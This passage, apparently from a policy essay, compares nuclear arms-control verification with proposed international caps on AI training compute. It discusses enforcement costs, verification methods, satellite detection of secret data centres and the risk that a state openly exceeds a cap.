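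Governments owned the missiles, but companies own most of the chips, so a government would need laws to make them comply with a cap, as the United States did when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. But private ownership might make a cap cheaper to keep. A retired missile earns nothing, while a company that can't use its chips for training can rent them out or use them to serve more customers, and demand for both is strong. A cap that cuts training by 80 percent could therefore cost a company much less than 80 percent of its chips' value, at least until its models fell behind those of a rival outside the treaty. Such a cap would still count as deep, because depth measures how much a treaty changes behaviour, not how much the change costs.

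Verifying a cap on training compute would differ from verifying a limit on missiles because a training run is a temporary event. An inspector who missed a missile one year could find it the next, and its owner could then destroy it. After a training run ends, the chips look the same as before, and the developer has a file that it can copy, so removing every copy of a forbidden model might be impossible.

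Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, though they had faced only a few serious attempts to cheat. He thought that, with enough preparation, AI treaties could become about as manageable to verify as nuclear ones. That preparation is far from complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six possible ways to check large-scale AI work. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start fairly soon. Methods that use the chips themselves or attached monitoring devices can probably be evaded until researchers solve several technical problems.

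Secret data centres would be a particular problem for a low cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. It notes that Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. On Scher and colleagues' training assumptions, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day, but would need about 19 months to match the compute used to train Grok 4 and more than three years to reach 10²⁷. The cap that would force the largest cut is therefore the easiest to break in secret. A cap of 10²⁷ would be much easier to enforce but might not constrain training at first.

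A country could also openly exceed the cap, because these proposals limit how chips are used but leave them in place. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to make their treaty easier to sign. At its estimated rate, xAI's Colossus 2 alone could do as much computation in about five days as was used to train Grok 4. By comparison, the United States would need many months to add warheads to its submarines.
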